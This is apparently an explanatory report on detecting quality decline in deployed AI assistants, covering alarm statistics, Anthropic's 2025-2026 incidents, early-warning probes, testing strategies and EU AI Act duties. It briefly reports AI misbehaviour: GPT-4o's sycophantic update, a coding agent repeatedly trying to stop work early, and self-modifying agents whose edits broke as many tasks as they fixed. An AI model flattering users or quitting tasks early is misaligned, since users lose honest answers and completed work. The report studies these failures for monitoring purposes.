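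This CUSUM chart gives a false alarm about once in 134 weeks and takes about 3.6 weeks to catch a doubling of the error rate, both slightly better than the alarm at eight. It helps more with smaller changes, catching a rise to 1.5% in about 9 weeks instead of 12. It is a little slower for large jumps. If the error rate jumped to 5%, the alarm at eight would sound in the first week about 98% of the time, and the CUSUM chart's alarm about 93% of the time.

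These figures assume that the bank knows its normal error rate. If that rate is actually 1.2%, an alarm set at eight will sound about every 33 weeks instead of every 87, even though quality has not changed. Ordinary variation can also be larger than the calculation allows, for example if customers ask harder questions at the end of the tax year. To handle such variation, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* that hospitals predict each result from known influences, such as the season, and chart only the difference between the prediction and the result. A fixed baseline may not be enough for agents that learn or whose users adapt to them, according to *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026).

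*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) tried two simple change tests on customer-support records from two brands. The records came from a system that reuses stored answers, and each was labelled by whether the reused answer would have been correct. For the brand whose rate of correct answers had shifted, one test raised a flag in the fifth of eight batches and the other about 60% of the way through. Neither raised a flag for the stable brand. The tests were run on old data, and one stable brand is very little evidence about false alarms. By the formula for clean samples, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 95%.

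### Watching many groups at once

A single chart for the whole service can miss a fault that affects only a few customers, so the bank may want separate charts for 20 groups, such as students and joint-account holders. If reviewers read 300 conversations from each group and use the alarm at eight, the chance that at least one chart gives a false alarm in a given week is 1 − (1 − 0.0115)^20, or about 21%, which is roughly one week in five.

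Raising the threshold to ten would cut false alarms to about one every 49 weeks, but the bank would need 12 weeks on average to notice that the error rate in one group had doubled. It would also be reading 6,000 conversations a week. If it instead divided its original 300 conversations a week among the groups, reviewers would read 15 from each and expect one serious error per group about every seven weeks, so a doubling would take a long time to detect.

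The bank could detect a decline sooner by checking a second sample before raising an alarm. Suppose that when a group's error count reaches eight, the reviewers read another 300 random conversations from that group and raise an alarm only if they find six or more errors in the new batch. False alarms across the 20 groups would then come about once a year, as with the threshold of ten, but the bank would catch a doubling of one group's error rate in about seven weeks instead of 12. The extra reading would average only about 70 conversations a week while nothing was wrong.

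Hospitals face the same problem. Sibanda and Sibanda (*The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, 2007) charted how often newborns had a low Apgar score, a quick rating of a baby's condition after birth. They used 2001 to 2004 records as a baseline for 2005 and monitored first-time mothers separately from other mothers. In simulations, Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (*Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, 2020) found that a CUSUM's results depend strongly on how many patients a hospital treats and how common the failure normally is. The bank therefore shouldn't use the same threshold for every group. With a threshold of eight, a group with a normal error rate of 2% would set off the alarm about every four weeks.

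### When the right answer comes late or never

So far we have assumed that reviewers can tell at once whether an answer is wrong. That is reasonable for answers about fees, but it may take years to find out whether advice to fix a mortgage rate was good. This wait adds to the delay shown in the chart.

Feng, Phillips and colleagues describe the same difficulty with medical algorithms. If an algorithm predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days, staff have to wait 30 days to score each prediction. They could instead check how well it predicts five-day survival and treat a change as a sign that something has gone wrong. This proxy need not meet the standards for judging a treatment, because a false alarm does much less harm than a wrong conclusion about a drug.

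Sometimes nobody can tell whether a prediction was correct because people acted on it. If an algorithm warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall and the staff treat the patient, a normal reading half an hour later could mean that the warning was wrong or that the treatment worked. The more useful the warnings are, the faster the algorithm will seem to get worse. The bank would have the same problem if its assistant warned customers about suspicious payments and the customers cancelled them.

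The bank could use many proxies, such as the share of customers who phone the next day or ask for a human. It can record some of them within hours and without grading. But a proxy can stay steady while quality collapses. Şenol (2026) found this with three common proxies in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*. In the test, a model tracked something like a budget or a warehouse over 100 turns and answered a question at every turn. With the whole conversation as its only memory, each of three models fell from about 60% correct in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20.

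GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% at the start to 8% in the last 20 turns. Over the same period, the similarity between repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Logical coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47, and agreement between repeated answers from 0.79 to 0.64, mostly after accuracy had collapsed. A model that has the wrong stock count can still reason consistently from it. Şenol used fairly small, older models and tasks with exact answers, so the size of the collapse may not apply to the bank's assistant. The warning about proxies probably does, since the student's wrong fee was also consistent and fluent.

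Even with correct answers at every turn, one conversation contains too little information. Şenol derives the smallest drop in accuracy that a monitor can reliably catch when it averages n answers:

smallest drop = (z₁s₀ + z₂s₁) / √n

Here s₀ and s₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong result before and after the drop. The z values are 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. If accuracy starts at 80% and the monitor averages the last 20 turns of one conversation, the smallest detectable drop is about 24 percentage points. Pooling 18 conversations reduces it to about 5 points. If the monitor checks at each of 67 turns and keeps the total false-alarm rate at 5%, these figures rise to 38 and 9 points. The formula treats answers as independent, and dependence between turns would make the smallest detectable drop larger.

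Monitoring also fails if quality is already falling while the operator records what is normal. In Şenol's test, the decline began in the first few turns, before the detectors had any period of good quality to compare with. The bank should therefore take its baseline from weeks that reviewers have graded, rather than assume that the first month after a release was normal.

### Two slow discoveries at Anthropic

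Anthropic has published accounts of two periods in which its service got worse. OpenAI noticed the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update within two days, but that update reached everyone, whereas Anthropic's faults affected different users at different times.

| Fault | Start | Fix | Days | Traffic affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
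| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4; no share given |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | about 10 and 18 | No share given |
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default; no share given |
| Repeated deletion of old reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Sessions that had been idle for over an hour; no share given |
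| Limit on the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7; no share given |

Users began complaining in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. By then, the routing fault had been active for about three weeks. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic between servers made the fault much worse. Complaints jumped that day, but staff did not immediately connect them with the change.

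The routing fault also affected users unevenly. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Google Cloud it stayed below 0.0004%.

The bank's weekly sample would have been slow to reveal such a fault. If 0.8% of its conversations went to a wrong server and half of those then contained a serious error, the overall error rate would rise from 1% to about 1.4%, and the alarm at eight would take about 16 weeks to sound. Even the worst hour would not help much, because an average hour contains about 300 of the bank's 50,000 weekly conversations, and the sample would include about two of them.

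The corrupted output was easier to recognise because some users who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answers. The compiler fault was much harder to recognise. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers had found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote that part of the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed another fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable words. This fault appeared only under certain conditions, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

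Before a release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety tests, checked some outputs by hand and gave the new version to a small group first. It says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy limits on reading conversations then slowed the diagnosis.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public notices, shows how hard it was to tell when the problem was over. On 9 September the company announced that it had resolved two separate issues. Three days later it added that one of them had also affected Opus 3. It closed the incident on 17 September, though the routing fix was still being rolled out to Bedrock.

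Anthropic promised more sensitive tests for distinguishing working set-ups from broken ones, continuous quality tests on the servers that customers use, and better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy. It also added a check for unexpected characters. The continuous tests seem the most valuable for detection, because the company knows the right answers in advance, can send the same questions to every server, and does not have to read anyone's conversations.

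The faults of spring 2026 were in Claude Code and related products, and Anthropic says the service through which other companies use its models was unaffected. In Anthropic's tests, the lower reasoning setting had produced slightly less intelligent answers with much shorter waits, and the company judged this worthwhile. It added notices and an easier way to change the setting, but most users kept the default. Anthropic had misjudged how much the drop in quality would matter to users, and a more sensitive alarm would not have corrected that.

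The tests missed the bug that deleted old reasoning, partly because a separate change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions staff tried. Many employees were also using a different build from the public one. Afterwards the company gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. With enough of the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The limit on answer length was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in a final answer. It caused a 3% drop on one test, and a drop that small is easy to miss. If a test normally has an 80% pass rate and the new prompt lowers it to 77%, the company needs about 2,300 independent attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a 5% false-alarm rate. It could use fewer attempts if it compared both versions on the same tasks.

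Anthropic promised to have more staff use the public build, to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It will also give changes that might make the model less capable a longer trial and a gradual release. It does not mention privacy as an obstacle this time.

Users also objected to the wait for an explanation. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Rajesh Jethwa, the technology chief of a software consultancy, said the explanation came about seven weeks after the first change. He argued that developers need notices during an incident, even before anyone knows the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that several users had cancelled their subscriptions.

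### What one user's records showed

One heavy user saw a decline in his own records. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions from 30 January to 1 April, with 234,760 tool calls. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, publicised the results.

The most useful measure was the number of files the agent read per edit, which fell from 6.6 in the period up to 12 February to 2.0 after 8 March. The share of edits to files that the agent had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. The user's interruptions rose from 0.9 per 1,000 tool calls to 5.9, and later to 11.4. An operator could chart these proxies for quality every day without grading any code.

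The analysis is weaker on causes. It covers one user's work on four projects, and Claude itself wrote it. The January logs, which held much of the user's earlier work, were lost. He also ran one to three sessions at once in February but five to ten or more in early March, so the later tasks may have been different. A script that caught the agent trying to stop early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he added each phrase to the script after seeing the agent use it, so the lack of earlier detections is weak evidence that the behaviour was new.

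The analysis also linked the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display. He named two other changes that could have reduced reasoning. In February the model began setting the length of its own reasoning, and in early March the default effort level fell.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the reported symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes, though Anthropic did not confirm every claim. The dates fit less well, because reads per edit had already fallen from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 a week later, before the first of the three changes. The February change to the model's thinking may explain part of the drop, or the user's work may have changed. A chart of reads per edit would have shown the drop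 in February, but someone would still have had to read the sessions to find out whether the code was worse.

### Warning before a failure begins

A weekly chart shows a decline only after customers have met many failures. A monitor that checks a single answer as the model writes it might prevent a failure, if its alarm comes early enough. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* that the usual ways of scoring such monitors ignore when the alarm comes. They separate three tasks: classifying a finished answer as good or bad, detecting a failure that is under way, and warning before a failure begins.

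The PREWARN evaluation method requires examples in which someone has marked the exact point where each failure starts. The tester uses one set of answers to set the monitor's threshold so that no more than a chosen share of healthy answers trigger false alarms. The tester then runs the monitor on new answers with the same threshold and compares the time of each alarm with the start of the failure.

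De Negri and colleagues applied this to answers that get stuck repeating themselves. They drew ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts from three small open models, Apertus, Llama and Mistral, and capped each answer at 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). A language model marked where the repetition began, and people checked its labels in the test sets. The monitors were probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity. They set the threshold to allow false alarms on 5% of healthy answers.

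The usual score for classification is AUROC, the chance that a monitor rates a random bad answer as more suspicious than a random good one. A trivial rule that flagged an answer only when it hit the length limit scored at least 0.998 on all three models, because every answer stuck in a loop runs to that limit. But the rule can't give any warning before an answer reaches the limit.

The probes differed much more when De Negri and colleagues looked at timing. These are the results for the simpler kind, which reads the model's activity without altering it:

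| Model | Alarms that came before the repetition | Same figure for random alarms | Median time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The Mistral probe still flagged 99% of the looping answers, so it detected loops well but was poor at warning of them in advance. Simple rules that looked for repeated text or unusual confidence gave hardly more early warnings than random alarms, because those signs mostly appear once the loop has begun. A more elaborate probe flagged far more of the text just before the loop, but this seldom made its first alarm much more likely to come before the loop. On prompts from sources not used in training, the early share for the simpler probes fell to 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral.

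Early warning also produces false alarms. On Apertus, about 32 in 1,000 test answers got stuck. The simpler probe would flag all 32, about 21 of them in time, but it would also flag about 54 of the 968 healthy answers. An operator who stopped every flagged answer would stop more good answers than bad ones. That may be acceptable if the system can try again, but not if a member of staff has to respond to each alarm.

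De Negri and colleagues tested only one kind of failure, which has an unusually clear starting point. Wrong mortgage advice, for example, may not have one. The difference between warning before a failure and detecting it afterwards still matters for any monitor advertised as an early warning. De Negri and colleagues cite a hospital system for predicting sepsis that scored 0.87 over all its predictions, but only 0.62 on those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. On predictions made before doctors had begun tests or treatment, it scored 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. If the bank buys a monitor to stop wrong payments, it should ask how often the alarm comes before the money has left the account.

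## Which improves a system more, targeted testing or sampling ordinary use?

The bank's assistant improves only when engineers find and repair failures, however quickly the bank notices a decline. Reviewers can look for failures where they expect them, or they can read random conversations and report any failures they find. Random reading usually misses rare failures, but it tends to find the most common ones first, so the resulting repairs may help more customers than those from targeted testing.

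Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1997), in *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability*, compared the two approaches for ordinary software. In debug testing, testers look for defects. In operational testing, they draw cases from the operational profile, which describes how the software is expected to be used, and see what fails. Most companies trusted debug testing, and only a small minority used operational testing. A development method called Cleanroom left out debug testing altogether, which disturbed experienced developers of software such as flight controls. Frankl and colleagues compared the methods by how often the program would fail in use after engineers had repaired everything the testers found, whereas earlier studies had mostly compared methods by their chance of finding at least one failure.

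### The failure rate that testing leaves behind

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998), a fuller version of the analysis, avoids the word "fault" because programmers can often stop the same failure with quite different changes. It instead uses "failure region" for the set of inputs that a particular repair would turn from failures into successes. If an outdated document makes a bank's assistant misquote overdraft fees, the failure region contains every conversation that replacing the document would correct.

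A region's operational failure rate, q, is the chance that a conversation from ordinary use falls in it. Its detection rate, d, is the chance that one targeted test does. Suppose the assistant has a single failure region and testers run T independent targeted tests. Each test misses the region with probability 1 − d, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − d)^T, and the failure rate stays at q. If any test hits the region, engineers repair it perfectly and the failure rate falls to zero. The expected failure rate after testing is therefore:

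0 × [1 − (1 − d)^T] + q × (1 − d)^T = q(1 − d)^T

A random conversation hits the region with probability q, so sampling ordinary use leaves q(1 − q)^T. With the same number of tests, targeted testing does better if d is greater than q.

The two kinds of test may not cost the same. If the budget pays for either D targeted tests or R random ones, targeted testing leaves the lower rate when (1 − d)^D is less than (1 − q)^R. For small rates, this is roughly:

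d × D > q × R

Suppose a targeted test takes ten minutes to write and check, and a random conversation takes two minutes to read. The bank can then review five random conversations in the time one targeted test takes. If a failure occurs in 1% of ordinary use, each targeted test would need about a 5% chance of finding it to be worth the extra time.

### Two failure regions in the bank's assistant

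The comparison becomes less obvious when there are several regions. Suppose the assistant has two:

- In region A, it misquotes an overdraft fee. This happens in 1% of conversations, or 500 a week.
- In region B, it pays the wrong person when a customer has two payees with the same name. This happens in 0.001% of conversations, or one every two weeks.

The bank's testers worry about payments, so each targeted test has a 0.1 chance of hitting B and only a 0.001 chance of hitting A. The bank applies the formula to each region and adds the results to get the total failure rate after testing. After 200 tests, the failure rate is 0.01 × 0.999^200 + 0.00001 × 0.9^200 with targeted testing and 0.01 × 0.99^200 + 0.00001 × 0.99999^200 with sampling.

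| After 200 tests and perfect repairs | Targeted tests | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having found at least one failure | almost 100% | 87% |
| Chance that A remains | 82% | 13% |
| Chance that B remains | almost 0% | 99.8% |
| Expected failure rate | 0.0082 | 0.0013 |
| Expected errors a week | 409 | 67 |

The targeted testers have almost certainly found a failure, but customers would hardly notice if it were fixed. Frankl and colleagues call the extreme case the "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and removing failures while the program's reliability barely improves.

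The testers aimed poorly here. A targeted test is ten times as likely as a random conversation to hit some failure, but nearly all of that advantage is in detecting B. Frankl and colleagues derive the best way to divide a fixed total detection rate among failures. Testers with a single test should concentrate on the most common failure and spread their effort more widely as the number of tests grows. For 200 tests, the best division of the same total is about 0.067 for A and 0.034 for B, which would leave an expected failure rate of 0.00000002. But to aim that well, the testers would need to know how common each failure is in ordinary use, and they can't learn that from targeted tests.

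*Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) made a similar criticism of tests for neural networks. Many testers searched for adversarial examples, inputs that cause a network to make mistakes, without considering how often such inputs occur in use. Zhao and colleagues proposed searching for the ones that users are relatively likely to produce.

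The best method can also change as testing goes on. In the bank's example, targeted testing catches up after about 7,000 tests. By then sampling has long since removed A, but it still has to find B, which it seldom encounters. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) reports that software researchers have improved reliability further by combining operational testing with techniques from debug testing.

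### When some failures do more harm

The model includes the number of failures but not the harm each one does. Suppose a misquoted fee costs a customer £5 and a misdirected payment costs £20,000. The expected loss after targeted testing is about £2,050 a week, nearly all of it from fees. After sampling it is about £10,300 a week, because B almost certainly remains. Targeted testing therefore does better on expected loss, although it leaves six times as many errors.

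The answer changes when one B failure does about 690 times as much harm as one A failure, which here means a misdirected payment of about £3,400. Also, if the bank relied on sampling live use, it would find B only after a customer's money had gone to the wrong person.

Frankl and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences of failures vary greatly, and suggest applying their results separately to failures of different severity. For payment errors alone, the bank would compare a detection rate of 0.1 with an operational rate of 0.00001, so targeted testing would be much more effective, but sampling would be more effective for fee errors alone.

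### Why a good average can hide a bad result

One testing method can leave a lower failure rate on average than another and still be less likely to reach a target rate. Frankl and colleagues describe a program with one large failure region, with a rate of 0.01, and five small ones, with rates of 0.001 each. The total failure rate is 0.015 and the target is 0.01, so the testers must use their six tests to find either the large region or all five small ones.

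Operational testing reaches the target 5.8% of the time. Debug testers spend one test on each region, with a 1% chance of finding the large one. If they are certain to find each small region, they always reach the target. If their chance of finding each small region is 70%, they reach the target 17.6% of the time, and if it is 50%, they reach it 4.1% of the time. At 50%, they still find at least one failure in 97% of attempts, and their average result is slightly better than that of operational testing (0.0124 against 0.0144). Therefore, good but imperfect intuition about where failures are is not enough to make debug testing the safer choice.

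Frankl and colleagues assumed a program with known failure regions. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, Pizza and Strigini (1998) also account for testers not knowing which of many possible faults their program contains. In their main example, a program may have up to 10 large failure regions, each with a 10% chance of being present and a failure rate of 0.002. It may also have up to 20 small ones, each with a 90% chance of being present and a failure rate of 0.00002. A debug test has a 0.000135 chance of hitting any given region that is present, whether large or small.

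| Tests | Average failure rate, operational | Average failure rate, debug | Programs with a large region left, operational | Programs with a large region left, debug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00236 | 0.00236 | 65% | 65% |
| 8,192 | 0.00031 | 0.00078 | under 0.00001% | 29% |
| 16,384 | 0.00026 | 0.00026 | almost 0% | 10.5% |
| 32,768 | 0.00019 | 0.00003 | almost 0% | 1.2% |

After 16,384 tests, the two methods have the same average, but about one in ten debug-tested programs is still nearly as bad as the average untested one. Even after 32,768 tests, when debug testing has a much better average, it leaves more very bad programs than sampling ordinary use does. Pizza and Strigini found the same pattern with an ideal debugger who knows every place where a failure region could be, but not which regions are large or likely. When the two methods had the same average, 21% of the debug-tested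 programs still had a large failure region, compared with 3.5% of those tested by sampling ordinary use.

Pizza and Strigini present this as a conjecture based on a few examples. If it is right, a bank with one assistant has a particular reason to sample ordinary use. It can't average its result over many assistants, and a targeted test suite that suits most banks' assistants could miss the main fault in its own.

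Debug testing does have an advantage when failures are already very rare, because operational testing is then very unlikely to find them. Frankl and colleagues argue that debug testing may achieve very high reliability in such cases but cannot demonstrate it, while demonstrating it by operational testing would take an impractical number of tests. In the bank's case, suppose engineers have repaired B but not A. The next 200 targeted tests then have an 82% chance (0.999^200) of all passing, even though the assistant still gives wrong answers in 1% of conversations.

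### Do the assumptions hold for language models?

Frankl and colleagues assume that repeating an input always gives the same result. With language models it often doesn't, and Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, notes that outputs can differ slightly even at the least random setting. For agents the variation can be large. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent with an unchanged set-up scored between 48.3% and 56.2% on one benchmark. Over three runs it solved 64.0% of the tasks at least once, but only 34.8% all three times.

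The formulas still apply when the assistant fails only some of the time. If it gives the wrong fee in half of its attempts at a question, both q and d for that region halve, so the comparison between them stays the same.

The assumption that testers notice every failure matters more, and it favours sampling. Someone who writes a targeted test usually knows the right answer in advance, but a reviewer reading a random conversation about overdrafts may not know the current fee. If reviewers noticed only one in ten of A's failures, the chance of finding A in a random conversation would fall from 0.01 to 0.001, the same as for a targeted test. Sampling would then leave an expected failure rate of about 0.0082 and lose its advantage.

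The model also assumes that failure regions do not overlap, but engineers can often prevent the same wrong answer in more than one way. Suppose that withdrawing old documents would correct 0.6% of conversations, that making the assistant look up every fee would correct 0.8%, and that these figures include 0.5% that either repair would correct. Together the repairs would correct 0.9%, not 1.4%. Once the bank had withdrawn the documents, the fee lookup would correct only another 0.3%. Overlap makes it harder to predict what a repair will achieve, but it does not clearly favour either kind of testing.

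### Do repairs cause new failures?

Perfect repair is probably the model's least realistic assumption when it is applied to language models. Frankl and colleagues define a fix as a change that adds no new failures, which they admit is a simplification even for ordinary programs. A programmer can often change one function without affecting the rest of the program, but a new line in a system prompt can affect every answer.

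Commey measured this with five versions of a prompt, two small open models and 30 cases for each of three tasks. Stricter instructions about the output format helped both models extract data. But adding general rules to the user's prompt lowered one model's score for answering from retrieved documents with proper citations from 26 out of 30 to 9. These changes were general improvements rather than repairs of known failures. The limit on answer length that made Claude Code worse was closer to a repair, because Anthropic wanted to curb Opus 4.7's wordiness. That wordiness also made the model better at hard problems.

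Retraining a model can have larger side effects. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to keep a correct answer when a user objects without giving a reason, then tested whether the models would still correct a wrong answer when given real evidence. The training made the models yield less in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. In 9 of those 12, it also made them worse at accepting evidence in at least one of the two forms tested. In the worst case, yielding fell by 33 percentage points and correct updating fell by about 50 points.

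Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may explain why training on both at once only partly solved the problem. If the bank trained its assistant to resist customers who insist on a refund, it would also have to test the assistant with customers who can prove they are owed one.

Editing a single fact in a model can also change unrelated behaviour. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) reports that after such edits, models became more willing to endorse harmful actions and digressed into politics, although a standard score for their persona hardly changed. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) tested methods for repairing one coding problem at a time and found larger side effects on other problems in the smaller of its models.

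Replacing the whole model usually improves some answers and makes others worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates within families of small open models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points, but on one set of programming problems, each new model failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 problems its predecessor had solved. No single warning sign reliably predicted which answers would get worse.

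The clearest count of repairs and side effects comes from *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026), which analysed public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose agents rewrite their own code. The system picks one of an agent's failures at random, a model proposes an improvement, and a coding agent makes the change. Out of 58 software tasks from a benchmark, a typical edit repaired about 7 and broke about 6. Some of those results would probably have changed without any edit, because the system tested each agent only once.

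The edits were also no more likely to repair the failures that prompted them than other failures. Of the 145 edits that Rong He could check, 8.3% repaired the failure that had prompted them, while 11.6% of the same agents' other failures were repaired, a difference that could be due to chance. The lack of targeting may be partly because the system's instructions asked for general improvements. In separate experiments with small models, showing one of the models the relevant failure did help it repair that failure. Gains on unseen questions came mainly where the failures had an identifiable cause that the model could repair, as with the bank's outdated document.

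The Darwin Gödel Machine's best score on the benchmark rose to 50%. When the system built on every working edit regardless of its score, it started at 20% and never got above 23.3% in 80 rounds. Rong He ran a simulation in which edits had no effect on average but the rule favouring high-scoring agents still applied, and the best score was typically 51%. Selection after the edits could therefore explain the whole improvement, though the simulation does not rule out other causes.

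Other studies also suggest that testing a repair matters at least as much as the idea behind it. *Harness-R1* (2026) found that strong models often proposed plausible changes to an agent's harness (the prompts, tools and rules around its model), but the gains were unstable and performance sometimes fell. The models had not rerun the agent to see what their changes did. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), sensible edits aimed at recurring failures mostly saved time on tasks the agent could already do and left a core of hard tasks unsolved.

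*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a strict acceptance rule. An agent studied its own failures and proposed small changes. The system kept a change only if scores rose on at least one of two sets of tasks and fell on neither. Scores improved on both sets in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. For one model, the pass rate rose from 40.5% to 61.9% on tasks whose transcripts the agent had not seen. The true gain may be smaller, because the system used scores on those same tasks to decide which changes to keep.

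A repair's side effects can outweigh the benefit of fixing a rare failure. Suppose each repair to the bank's prompt causes new errors in 0.05% of conversations, or 25 a week. Repairing A is still worthwhile because it removes 500 errors a week, but repairing B removes only one error every two weeks, so it would raise the total failure rate. Targeted testing can lead to many repairs like B's, while sampling tends to lead to fewer repairs that each remove more errors. Pizza and Strigini likewise thought operational testing would look better once testers counted the cost of repairs.

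The severity of the errors can again reverse the conclusion. If the 25 new errors are misquoted fees, they cost customers £125 a week, and the repair to B saves £10,000. But the bank could avoid most of the risk by having its payment software ask the customer to confirm the payee, instead of adding an instruction to the prompt. It could not rely on noticing the side effects of a prompt change, because a random sample of 1,000 conversations has only a 39% chance of including any of the new errors.

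## What do laws and certification schemes require after release?

The bank chose its 1% limit itself, and few regulators would have set one for it. Most rules on AI after release require companies to monitor their systems, report problems and fix them, but let the companies decide how good a system has to be. These duties are growing, at least in medicine. Harvey (2026) observes in *Sharp focus* that in 2026 Britain, the EU and the United States all shifted some of their scrutiny of medical AI from approval to the period after release. But lawmakers wrote many of the rules with image classifiers and scoring programs in mind, so those rules fit chat assistants unevenly.

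### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on the providers of high-risk systems. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and sells or uses it under its own name. Whatever kind of AI it uses, a system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device, or because it serves a listed use such as recruitment, exam grading or credit scoring.

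Suppose the bank also has customers in Ireland. Its assistant explains fees, which is not a listed use, so the main duty is to let customers know that they are talking to a machine. If the bank used the same language model to decide who is creditworthy, that loan assistant would be high-risk, and three articles of the act would govern its evaluation:

| | Article 43: conformity assessment | Article 72: post-market monitoring | Article 73: incident reporting |
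|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Certification before release | Certification, continued after release | Failure detection |
| Evidence | A technical file and test results | Data on performance throughout the system's life | A report on each serious incident |
| Who supplies it | The provider, sometimes with an outside assessor | The provider, partly from its customers' data | The provider |
| After a bad result | The provider may not release the system | The provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it | The provider investigates and corrects the fault, and the authority can order more |

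For most listed uses, including credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment alone. An outside assessor, called a notified body, takes part for some biometric systems and for products whose own safety laws require one. The act sets no general limit on errors. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. The bank would therefore have to declare a figure like its 1%, but it would still choose that figure itself.

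A provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider described in advance do not count as substantial modifications. A bank that edits its prompts every week would benefit from describing the expected edits, and the test for each, in the original file. A certificate that a notified body issues for a listed use can last up to four years. A system released weekly would go through about 200 versions in that time.

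Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data that let it evaluate the system's "continuous compliance" with the act. That is a certification aim, but the article does not require a random sample, a statistical test or a minimum number of cases. A provider could probably satisfy the wording with complaints and error logs, which can reveal faults but not how common they are.

Article 73 is narrower and covers only serious incidents, meaning those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must tell the national authority as soon as it establishes a link between the incident and its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The normal limit is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days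 for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A loan assistant that turned people down because of their ethnicity would trigger a report, but thousands of wrong answers about a £3 fee would not. Because the limits run from when the provider becomes aware of an incident, they don't shorten the delay in detecting it. The next section discusses whether such duties discourage companies from looking for incidents.

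Under Article 73, the provider also may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authority. An engineer who finds that the loan assistant discriminates can still shut it down immediately, but should keep the faulty version intact and notify the authority before rewriting the prompt.

Failure to meet a provider's main duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

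### What applies in December 2026

The bank's loan assistant would not have to meet these requirements yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates apply to the first three sections of the act's Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set out what their providers must do. Articles 43, 72 and 73 are outside those sections, but they cover only high-risk systems, so on the natural reading they have little effect until the definition applies.

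| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation and risk duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

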